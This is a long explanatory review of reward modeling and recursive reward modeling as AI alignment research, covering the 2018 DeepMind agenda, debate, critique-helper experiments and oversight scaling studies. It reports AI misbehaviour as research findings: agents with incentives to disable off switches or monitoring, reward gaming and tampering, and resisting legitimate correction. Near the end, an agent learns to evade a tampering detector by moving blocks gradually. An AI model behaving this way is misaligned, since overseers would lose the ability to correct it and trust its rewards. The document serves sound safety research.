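Leike later conceded more exceptions to the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, noted that it's easier to encrypt something than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. He argued that exceptions matter only if they include tasks people want AI to do, and he expected the assumption to hold for academic research. He was less sure that anyone has a good way to evaluate economic policy. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gave moral philosophy as another hard case. He could judge whether a book on the subject was novel or interesting, but he didn't know how to judge whether it had changed his values in the right direction.

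Evaluating an outcome may be too hard for people even when it is easier than producing that outcome. Leike and colleagues list things that people struggle to evaluate directly, including machine code, a folded protein and the delayed effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Unaided users can't train agents for such tasks by reward modeling, so the recursive part of the agenda is meant to have other agents help them evaluate.

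### One method for a whole class of problems

If both assumptions hold, the payoff is large. Researchers had identified many design specification problems, in which an agent's incentives conflict with what its user intended. The agenda gives five examples:

- **Off switches:** the agent has an incentive to prevent people from turning it off, or to turn itself off.
- **Side effects:** it has no incentive to avoid damage unrelated to its goal, even if the damage is irreversible.
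- **Absent supervisors:** it has an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching and to disable monitoring.
- **Containment:** it may have an incentive to get around restrictions on where it can act.
- **Subagents:** it may have an incentive to create other agents to help it, and these may be unaligned.

In the interview, Leike said he wanted to solve the whole class at once instead of finding a separate fix for each problem. The reasoning is that people understand all these concepts, even though they are hard to define formally. If a reward model can learn such concepts from feedback, as the first assumption implies, it can give low reward to behavior that violates them.

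Leike and colleagues back this up with a short existence proof. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves well and avoids all of these problems, where a history is the record of everything the agent has observed and done. Every few steps, the agent gets a reward that depends on its history $h$ so far:

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

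A misstep stays in the history forever, so an agent that leaves $H$ earns nothing from then on. An optimal policy therefore stays in $H$. Strictly speaking, the proof needs not just the paper's condition that $H$ isn't empty but also a policy that can stay in $H$ whatever happens by chance, because otherwise even the best policy will sometimes leave.

The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists, but it takes $H$ as given, and specifying $H$ is the original problem. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a reward model can represent this function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data or generalize correctly. It also doesn't show that a trained agent will come close enough to the optimal policy. Suppose an agent behaves well until it has collected 99 of 100 equal rewards, then disables its off switch. It has earned 99% of the possible reward, so a policy can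 be nearly optimal and still do something unacceptable.

### The five challenges

Leike and colleagues organize these difficulties into five challenges and match them with ten possible remedies, which they present as directions to explore.

| Challenge | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
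| Feedback distribution | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

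**Amount of feedback.** A reward model could be a lookup table if labels were unlimited, but with a realistic number of labels it has to generalize. Leike and colleagues thought this might get easier with more capable agents, which may already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation that the user can build on. Hierarchical feedback would let a user comment on a novel at different levels, from detailed spelling corrections to the overall plot. Uncertainty estimates would let the system request labels where they would be most useful, although a version of this had not helped in the Atari experiments.

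**Feedback distribution.** The reward model also has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that the agent explores promising behavior and avoids bad behavior. Leike and colleagues say they don't know a principled solution. Online feedback helps, and a model that recognizes unfamiliar input can defer to a person. They also suggest changing the network's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how it generalizes. Typical networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so their predicted reward for extreme inputs goes toward plus or minus infinity.

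Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the reward function mistakenly gives high reward to unwanted behavior and the agent exploits this, as the boat did in CoastRunners. A better reward model would solve the problem in principle, but whether this can work in practice is an open question, which they call "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Their encouraging examples came from simple grid worlds, Atari and simulated robots. Besides online feedback, they suggest training agents to look for loopholes, which the user can then review and label, although this could require more feedback than users can provide.

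In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. It might alter the user's feedback, the observations that reach the reward model, the reward model's code or the memory that stores the reward. For example, a bug in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory use it to raise its own score. Preventing tampering requires protecting the software, hardware and feedback, as in ordinary computer security, because a more accurate reward model wouldn't stop it.

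A second defense is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts the results of its actions and plans ahead. It would score each predicted future with its current reward model. In the running example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent gets reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The agent could rewrite its reward function to favor rocks, which may be easier to collect. But its current reward function would give a low score to a future in which it collects rocks, so the agent has nothing to gain from the change.

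The same logic could give an agent a reason to resist a legitimate correction. If the user really wanted rocks, the current reward function would also give a low score to a future in which the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such corrections as tampering too. Online feedback works by updating the reward model, so an agent that plans this way would also need a design that keeps it from blocking updates.

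**Unacceptable outcomes.** Researchers can restart a simulation after the worst possible result, but in the real world a cooking robot might use poisonous ingredients, or an assistant might send an email it should never have written. Off-policy feedback would let the user judge situations that haven't happened, and an agent that plans ahead could then avoid them. Online feedback isn't among the remedies because it arrives only after the agent has acted. Side-constraints would block dangerous actions altogether. Leike and colleagues note that this can work better than a penalty, which a larger later reward could outweigh, but it requires someone to know which actions are dangerous.

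Even with a correct reward model, an agent may fail to learn the behavior it rewards. For example, the agent trained on the true score in Montezuma's Revenge made almost no progress. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap. They define the gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be optimizing, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behavior. This definition is less exact than it sounds, because they also say that behavior doesn't determine a unique reward function.

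The agenda lists causes including overly sparse rewards, stalled training and too little exploration. One response would be to adapt the reward model to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering the agent well away from unsafe states. The reward model would then no longer describe only what the user wants, which would weaken the separation between learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it.

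*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) identifies a more worrying version of the gap, in which training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the one it was trained on. The paper calls the problem of preventing this mismatch inner alignment. In the interview, Leike called such optimizers an open question and said he would like to see a demonstration of how one could arise unexpectedly in training.

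### Evidence that an agent is safe

Even if training works, users need a reason to trust the result. Leike and colleagues hoped that developers could eventually produce safety certificates, such as a score on a secret test held by a third party or a proof that a computer can check. They discuss five sources of trust: design choices, testing, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a network), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. One design would split the policy into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that the user could approve the plan first. Formal verification could prove that a policy meets a specification. But if the specification is learned from data, the proof is only as reliable as the learned model, and a policy trained to pass the check could exploit loopholes in the specification.

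### What the agenda says about language

DeepMind (2017) had already suggested letting people give feedback in natural language. In the 2018 agenda, an instruction could serve as a task label, so one reward model could score the same behavior differently depending on what the user had asked for. Instructions would also arrive separately from the agent's observations, which should make them harder to fake.

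Users could also give feedback in words, if a system could translate it into the format the reward model trains on. This could be much more efficient than other forms of feedback. It would also help with hypothetical situations the agent has never encountered, which are difficult to generate as realistic video but which a user can describe in a sentence. The agent could learn from these descriptions much as people learn about dangers from stories.

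Leike and colleagues also thought that a reward model that represented situations in language might generalize better, because few inputs would be unfamiliar if its training examples covered the space of possible paragraphs densely enough. Such a model might also be easier for people to understand, although it would probably need special training to make its descriptions match its internal workings rather than rationalize them.

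Finally, existing prose and video contain a lot of information about what people want. Most of it lacks labels that a reward model could use directly, but a model could first learn from it without labels, or people could annotate it. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating all the feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour.

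In most of these proposals, language helps train an agent that acts in some other environment. The agenda includes writing tasks, such as novels and research papers, but language models are not its main proposed testbed for reward modeling.

### Is the user safe?

The agenda treats the user's judgment as the standard. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, questioned this in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing the paper. Dai argued that people's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations. A very intelligent AI might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment becomes unreliable, just as a neural network can fail on data unlike its training data. Dai thought this could count as a form of reward hacking, but the paper didn't mention it.

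Leike replied that the problem was obviously important and that DeepMind was thinking about it. He said a person giving feedback should at least notice when their judgment is unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. But he considered the problem out of scope for the agenda, which dealt with one agent and one user because he and his colleagues thought that was the hardest technical part of alignment.

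Dai didn't think the problem could be divided that way, because it affects what it means to align an agent to even one user. In Dai's example, the user is itself an AI, whose learned values give sensible answers in familiar situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses everywhere else. Another agent tries to help by maximizing those values and ends up in a situation where the answers are random. That agent is aligned by a simple definition, since it is doing what the user's values favor, but Dai expected many people to find this unacceptable.

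The objection is serious for online feedback because if the user's judgment has become unreliable, further labels will train the reward model on the user's mistakes. Dai did suggest that the agenda could be defended more modestly, since nobody yet knew how to align an agent even to a user who could be assumed safe, and solving that easier problem might provide tools for the full one. In that case, Dai wrote, researchers should make clear which problems would remain, to avoid making alignment look easier than it is.

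## How would recursive reward modeling work, and does the case for it hold?

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone. The user first trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task that a person can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate $A_2$ on a harder task, and so on, with each agent $A_{k-1}$ helping the user evaluate $A_k$.

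The helper might summarize large amounts of data, supply background information, interpret the inner workings of $A_k$ or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off. Its task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent under evaluation. The assumption that evaluating is easier than doing guarantees this only if it holds at every level. Leike and colleagues describe training one agent after another because that is easier to picture, but they thought it might be better in practice to train all the agents together, so that each helper practices on the kind of work it will have to evaluate. The agents could be copies of one network in different roles.

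One proposed example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read an entire novel to give one piece of feedback, which is slow and expensive. Helper agents could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write a good novel.

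### From a chip design to a single reward model

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike worked through a different case, an agent that designs computer chips. It produces a plan so complicated that even an expert in chip design couldn't understand all of it. But the expert does know what makes a chip good, and the procedure starts from there:

1. The user lists the criteria, such as how many calculations the chip performs per second and how it handles heat.
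2. For each criterion, the user defines a task for a helper. The heat helper, for example, receives the design and its documentation and has to write a report on the chip's thermal properties.
3. The user asks whether a person could judge such a report. If not, the user breaks down the evaluation of the report in the same way. One helper might check the estimate of how much heat each part produces, and another the estimate of how fast that heat escapes.
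4. The splitting stops at tasks that a person can do or judge directly. The user trains the agents for these tasks first, by ordinary reward modeling.
5. Once these agents work well enough, they help the user train the report writers.
6. The user reads the finished reports on a chip design and combines them into one verdict.

Running this whole tree of agents and people for everything the designer does would be impractical, so the last step is to train one reward model to predict the evaluation the whole tree would produce. The designer then trains on these predictions. In the numbering above, the agents that check estimates are $A_1$, the report writers are $A_2$ and the designer is $A_3$.

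The designer still learns from a reward model, so it could exploit that model's mistakes as the Atari agents did. Online feedback would catch this only if the tree kept producing new evaluations, and each evaluation requires a full round of reports.

Leike expected human experts to choose the criteria, and thought three to five levels would be enough for many tasks. Beyond that, even the experts might not know how to break down the evaluation, and agents would have to propose the breakdown themselves, which he called "very, very far future stuff".

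### A plan and its worst flaw

The theoretical argument that more levels can reach harder tasks comes from complexity theory. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and the agenda adapts it. In plain reward modeling, the agent looks for a behavior $x$ that the user approves of. This can be written as $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ means "the user approves of $x$". Problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, have this form, and here the user does the checking.

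A helper adds a second part to the formula. In the comments on the forum post by Vika, one reader couldn't see how breaking up a task resembled a logical formula, and Leike replied with an example. One agent, the planner, proposes a plan $x$. Another, the critic, names the plan's worst flaw $y$. The user only has to decide whether $y$ is a real flaw and how serious it is, and then judges the plan on that basis. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that plan $x$ passes despite objection $y$. The planner wins if the plan passes and the critic wins if it fails, so the planner needs a plan that survives every possible objection:

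$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

The user still makes one quick check, but the critic has searched through the possible objections on the user's behalf. (The agenda and the comment number the agents in opposite order. In the agenda, $A_2$ proposes $x$ and $A_1$ responds with $y$, while in Leike's comment $A_1$ is the planner and $A_2$ the critic.)

Each further agent, such as a third that defends the plan with a reply $z$, adds another "there is" or "for every". In *AI safety via debate*, each extra round reaches one step higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that begins with P and NP. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can reach PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Leike and colleagues add that almost every formal statement mathematicians care about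 alternates between "there is" and "for every" a finite number of times, and they take this to suggest that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general range of tasks.

These results assume that every agent plays optimally. Christiano pointed out in the forum thread that this makes the analogy loose, because training doesn't really find the best action at each step. The formula covers every $y$, but a real critic offers only the flaws it finds, and if it misses the fatal one, a bad plan passes. *AI safety via debate* likewise calls its complexity arguments "analogies only". The analogy also fits a critic better than it fits the helpers in the chip example, since a report on heat is not a search through all possible objections.

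*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Complexity classes such as NP and PSPACE are defined by the hardest cases of a problem, which even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the particular cases that occur in nature. The paper therefore argues that theories of oversight should center on learning. For the chip designer, this would mean asking whether its helpers have learned enough about the designs it actually produces, a question complexity classes can't answer.

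### Where the chain could break

The list of criteria has to be complete. If the user asks about speed and heat but forgets durability, the chip designer may give up durability for a small gain in speed, and no helper will report it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the criteria while another looks for omissions, or judging the list by real-world results. But the second agent might overlook the same things as the expert, and real-world results can arrive too late for a task with serious or delayed consequences.

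The tree also has to end in judgments that people can make reliably. Leike didn't know how to build a training signal for the higher-level questions in areas where solid facts are difficult to get, such as moral philosophy.

Even with complete criteria and firm ground, the helpers will make mistakes that become part of the next agent's training. Leike and colleagues thought one could argue for the safety of the whole hierarchy by something like mathematical induction. If the first agent is aligned, and every aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor, then all of them are aligned. The argument requires a limit on how far errors accumulate, and the agenda leaves open whether one exists.

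Suppose each level gives the right verdict 95% of the time when the level below it was right, errors are independent, and no level corrects an earlier mistake. Then all five levels of a five-level chain are right in $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of cases. Keeping the whole chain at 95% would take about 99% accuracy at every level. Even at a single level, if a user relies on three helpers that are each right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

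The actual figure could be better or worse. Leike and colleagues hoped that training could dampen small mistakes, for instance by using several agents for the same job or by training agents to look for errors. But if the agents are copies of one network, as the agenda suggests they might be, they may make the same mistakes, so using several would help little. The agent at the top is also trained to get high reward, so it will tend to find the cases where the verdict is too generous rather than meet errors at random. In the interview, Leike said his team had done little work on error accumulation so far.

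### How much of this was new?

Wei Dai asked in the same forum thread whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that more people would be working on Christiano's ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind didn't seem to have a separate approach.

Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. When he and his colleagues developed recursive reward modeling, they had understood Christiano's "amplification" as a different approach, which their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. In that approach, a model learns to answer questions by copying how an expert would break them into smaller ones. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it might first estimate how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage.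 In recursive reward modeling, the agent can reach its result by any method, and the user breaks down only the evaluation. Leike and his colleagues thought imitation was meant to produce agents that people could understand and trust better, but that it might not be economically competitive.

Christiano defined iterated amplification more broadly, as training that alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by splitting a task into pieces and running the agent on each one. Distillation then trains an efficient agent to match the result. The hope is that both steps preserve alignment. In the chip example, the tree of helpers amplifies the user's judgment, and training on the resulting verdicts distills that judgment into a reward model and a designer. Christiano agreed that recursive reward modeling fits this framework, though he understood that DeepMind's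 researchers had developed it mostly independently.

Leike had also counted debate and even AlphaGo as forms of amplification, and said it wasn't obvious to him what didn't count. Christiano didn't think debate fit the definition at first sight. In debate, the user picks the debater who made the most true and useful statements, which works only if it is easier to argue for the truth than for a lie. Leike's planner and critic are similar to debaters, but he noted that in recursive reward modeling the human is more closely involved, judgments don't have to be yes or no, and the behavior doesn't have to be text.

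Christiano and Irving believed that debate and iterated amplification were nearly equivalent, in that probably either both would work or neither would. If they were right, experiments with debate are also evidence about recursive reward modeling. Dai's suspicion was largely justified, since the recursion was not new. The agenda's contribution was to work out what it would take to use the recursion for agents that act in the world.

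### An idea in search of a test

In December 2019, a year after the agenda came out, Leike said recursive reward modeling was "basically only in the idea stage". Testing it required a task too hard for people to judge directly, because otherwise they wouldn't need the helpers. But the task also had to be easy enough for the agents of the time, and few tasks met both conditions.

Chess could be adapted to test recursive reward modeling. Researchers would pretend that no program could tell who had won, and ask an amateur to judge whether the board showed checkmate. A helper agent could make this much easier by coloring the squares under threat. Leike didn't consider this an ideal test. Machine learning could already play chess, so the result wouldn't impress anyone. The experiment would show how well training copes with occasional wrong labels, but he thought there were easier ways to study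 that.

Language models provided better tasks for recursive reward modeling. Books are too long for a person to check every summary against the original, and a model that could summarize a page but not a book was useful enough to help with the checking.

### Summarizing books from summaries

By the time of the first large test, Leike had moved to OpenAI, where he and Christiano managed the project's team. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize novels. Their system cuts a book into passages and summarizes each one. It then joins a series of these summaries, often 10 to 13, summarizes the result, and repeats this until one summary covers the book.

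People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. At the higher levels, they worked only from the summaries one level down, so they could give feedback quickly without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the data without this help would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. They call their method a form of recursive reward modeling, if one sees the lower-level summaries as helping people evaluate the higher-level ones.

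For the final test, they chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which had not been in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse and often read like a list of events.

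The results also show errors accumulating. Summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A person who judges the next summary from this one can't catch the mistake, because the text they are checking against already contains it. They would also miss themes that build up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

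More training at the higher levels didn't solve this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combines them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last of the large whole-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from the lower levels made the higher ones harder to train. They also fixed in advance how to split up a book, so the project didn't test whether people or agents can break down less orderly tasks.

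### Helpers that find flaws

OpenAI next tried another kind of helper, Leike's critic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human examples to point out flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then asked people to find as many flaws as possible. Half the time, people saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

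With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. Some of these might have been false alarms that people had accepted from the model, so Saunders and colleagues also had writers plant a flaw in some summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged about the same share of the critiques to be valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the help didn't noticeably lower people's standards.

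A second, less encouraging finding came when Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. The model could either estimate whether each answer was flawed or write a critique of each for people to rate. On summaries, the estimates worked better, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. The models seemed to detect some flaws that they couldn't or didn't put into words. This is a serious limitation for recursive reward modeling, because a helper is only useful to the user if it can explain what is wrong.

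McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and trained the critic with human feedback. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

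On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than the human critics did, but it invented far more bugs and complained more about trivial points. Both problems were less common when people edited its critiques, but still more common than when people worked alone.

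McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison may make CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

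These experiments are good evidence that one level of help works. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critique would work for it. They also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, because testing this by training models with and without the critic was too expensive.

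### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further levels of critique make judging easier. They gave 32 college graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions per subject. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two such answers, compared them and gave their own. A third group also saw two of these comparisons, and so on. In high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% at the first level of critique, 91% at the second and 94% at the third.

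Higher levels draw on more people's work, however, so Wen and colleagues also compared them with a majority vote among people at lower levels, using the same total effort. This comparison removed most of the second level's advantage over the first. In three of the five subjects, the remaining difference was smaller than one question. In mathematics it was about four percentage points, or between two and three questions. The third level, which they tried in two subjects, beat the majority votes by about three to four points.

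The more relevant test used questions that were hard for the participants but easier for AI. Participants judged answers and critiques from two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions the participants got right.

| Subject and model | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques | With AI critiques of critiques |
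|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Seeing two AI answers helped people a lot, and in all four cases they then did better than the model alone. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, while adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four. These differences are only a few questions, so they don't show that a third level is harmful, but they give little support to the claim that judging keeps getting easier.

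When models did all the judging themselves, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the first answers. Errors also accumulated. When both of the answers or critiques a model received were wrong, Wen and colleagues found that Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 recovered the right answer in 14% of cases at the first level, 5% at the second and 3% at the third. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in less than 2% of cases at every level. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may recover more often.

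### When the agent is more capable than its overseer

How far a chain of overseers can reach also depends on how much stronger each model is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with games in which one language model, the overseer, tries to stop another from deceiving or escaping it. The paper used Elo ratings, as in chess, for both general ability and skill in each role. It then calculated the odds of success for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

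Smaller steps make each check easier but give the chain more opportunities to fail. Suppose the overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 500 points higher in general ability. If general ability adds to both sides' skill at the same rate, the formula Engels and colleagues use gives a 15% chance of success in a single step. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, for an overall chance of 18%. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time, but the overall chance drops to 16%.

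They applied this to four games with a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. In both Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained little or nothing, yet the overseer's odds were best in Debate and worst in Wargames. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should also favor the overseer from the start. The percentages are weak evidence about recursive reward modeling, where the agents are not necessarily trying to defeat their overseer. Engels and colleagues also measured general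 ability by a public ranking of chatbots, which partly reflects what users like. But their results show that adding levels can't make up for checks that are too weak.

All of these experiments measured how well someone judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a stronger model with rewards from a weaker AI judge, which is closer to what the agenda proposed. With debate, the judge's performance stayed stable during training, but the trained model's accuracy leveled off below that of a model rewarded for verifiably correct answers. The paper's experiments dealt with mathematics, and results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments.

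The debater in the critic's role was hard to train. It learned to point out mistakes and exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right solution after the first debater had given a wrong one.

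## What did DeepMind do with reward modeling between 2018 and 2022?

Until March 2022, DeepMind's main reward modeling studies were in games, simulated worlds and robotics, and another of this kind appeared that November. These studies addressed the agenda's more immediate problems, such as unacceptable outcomes, reward tampering and the amount of feedback required. None of them tested recursive reward modeling, in which agents help people judge other agents. OpenAI ran the first large test of that method, using a language model.

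The papers usually name DeepMind but not a team, so their author lists are the best evidence of which team did the work. The studies of hypothetical behavior and of tampering share authors with the 2018 agenda and came from the safety researchers. The studies of robot arms and of a simulated house came from other groups at DeepMind.

### Feedback before anything goes wrong

Online feedback arrives only after the agent has acted, which can be too late outside a simulation. For example, an agent might drive a mobile robot into a ditch (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*). The agenda had included a suggestion to let the user judge situations that haven't happened yet. In December 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues turned this suggestion into a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization" (Reddy, Dragan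 and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*). Reddy was an intern at DeepMind, and Reddy's co-authors worked there or at the University of California, Berkeley.

ReQueST works as follows:

1. A neural network called a dynamics model learns from recorded behavior to predict what will happen after each action. It then serves as a simulator.
2. The system uses the simulator to make up short runs of behavior. It adjusts the sequence of actions until the simulated result is informative enough to show to a person.
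3. The person labels the states in each run as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The reward model trains on the labels, and the system makes up new runs using the updated model.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts acting in the real environment. It plans by simulating possible sequences of actions and choosing one with a high predicted reward.

The system looks for four kinds of runs in the second step. Runs with very high predicted reward show what the reward model overrates, and runs with very low predicted reward show what it underrates. The other two kinds are runs on which several reward models disagree and runs unlike those the person has already seen.

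ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is meant to find the kind of mistake that the Atari policies exploited in frozen reward models, but a person sees the mistake in simulation and can correct it before any agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple two-dimensional navigation task and a car racing game. The reward model learned to detect unsafe states before the agent started acting in the real environment. ReQueST helped most when the agent later started from situations unlike those in training, and its results were weaker when the situations stayed the same. The experiments had two major limitations. The dynamics model had learned from random exploration, which can itself be dangerous, and a program judged the simulated behavior in place of a real person.

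### Drawing rewards for a robot arm

Robots have no built-in score, and they can't gather experience faster than real time. Three months before ReQueST, *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) presented a way to get more feedback from each minute of human work. Cabi and colleagues all worked at DeepMind, but none had helped write the agenda.

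In reward sketching, a person watches a recording of a robot arm and draws a curve that shows how close the robot is to completing its task at each moment. The curve's values range from 0 to 1, and a zone at the top marks success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

Annotators largely agreed on which moments in a recording were better but drew their curves at different heights, so the reward model learned from the order of the moments. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another in the same recording, training pushed the model's prediction to be at least 0.1 higher too. This is still learning from comparisons, but a 20-second recording has 200 frames and so almost 20,000 possible pairs. Although many pairs are too close in height to use or nearly repeat one another, a sketch still provides far more information than a single choice between two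 clips.

The reward model then scored the laboratory's stored recordings, including those of robots doing other tasks. The policies trained entirely on these recordings, without moving a robot. To teach the robot to stack a green object on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 recordings, and the reward model labeled the rest of the roughly 37,900. The recordings of other tasks were essential, since policies trained without them almost always failed.

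The finished policies lifted the green object in 80% of ordinary trials and stacked it in 60%. With objects that had never appeared in training, the success rates were 50% for lifting and 40% for stacking. These percentages are rough because each test used only ten starting positions.

Reward hacking appeared on real robots too. Early policies exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for cases where the reward model gave high reward to unwanted behavior. People sketched rewards for recordings of that behavior, and a new policy trained on the corrected rewards. The reward model typically needed two or three rounds of this to become good enough.

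In another experiment, people gave feedback while the robot trained, as in the Atari work. The robot learned to plug a USB stick into a computer, and its success rate passed 80% within eight hours. It started with 100 demonstrations, for which people had also sketched rewards, and needed only about 65 further sketches. The method suits tasks in which a person can see steady progress. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to sketch rewards for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters.

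### Rewards the agent can move

More accurate feedback doesn't help if the agent can change the reward after the person has given it. The safety researchers studied this kind of tampering in two papers from November 2020. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It could get the user hooked on games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. Its ratings would then go up for reasons the user might never have endorsed.

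Ordinary simulators can't reproduce this problem because the agent can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. Kumar and colleagues therefore built REALab, a 3D world in which the reward exists only as the distance between two blocks. The program that gives feedback sets the distance, and the agent reads its reward from it. But the agent can also push or throw the blocks.

The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested agents in a room with small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to tamper with its reward by moving the blocks. It did so in 78% of episodes and earned an average of only 1 real point, while an agent with a secure reward channel earned 14.8.

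The researchers also tried penalizing tampering. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But like a frozen reward model, the detector was vulnerable to an agent trained against it. The new agent learned to avoid detection by moving the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

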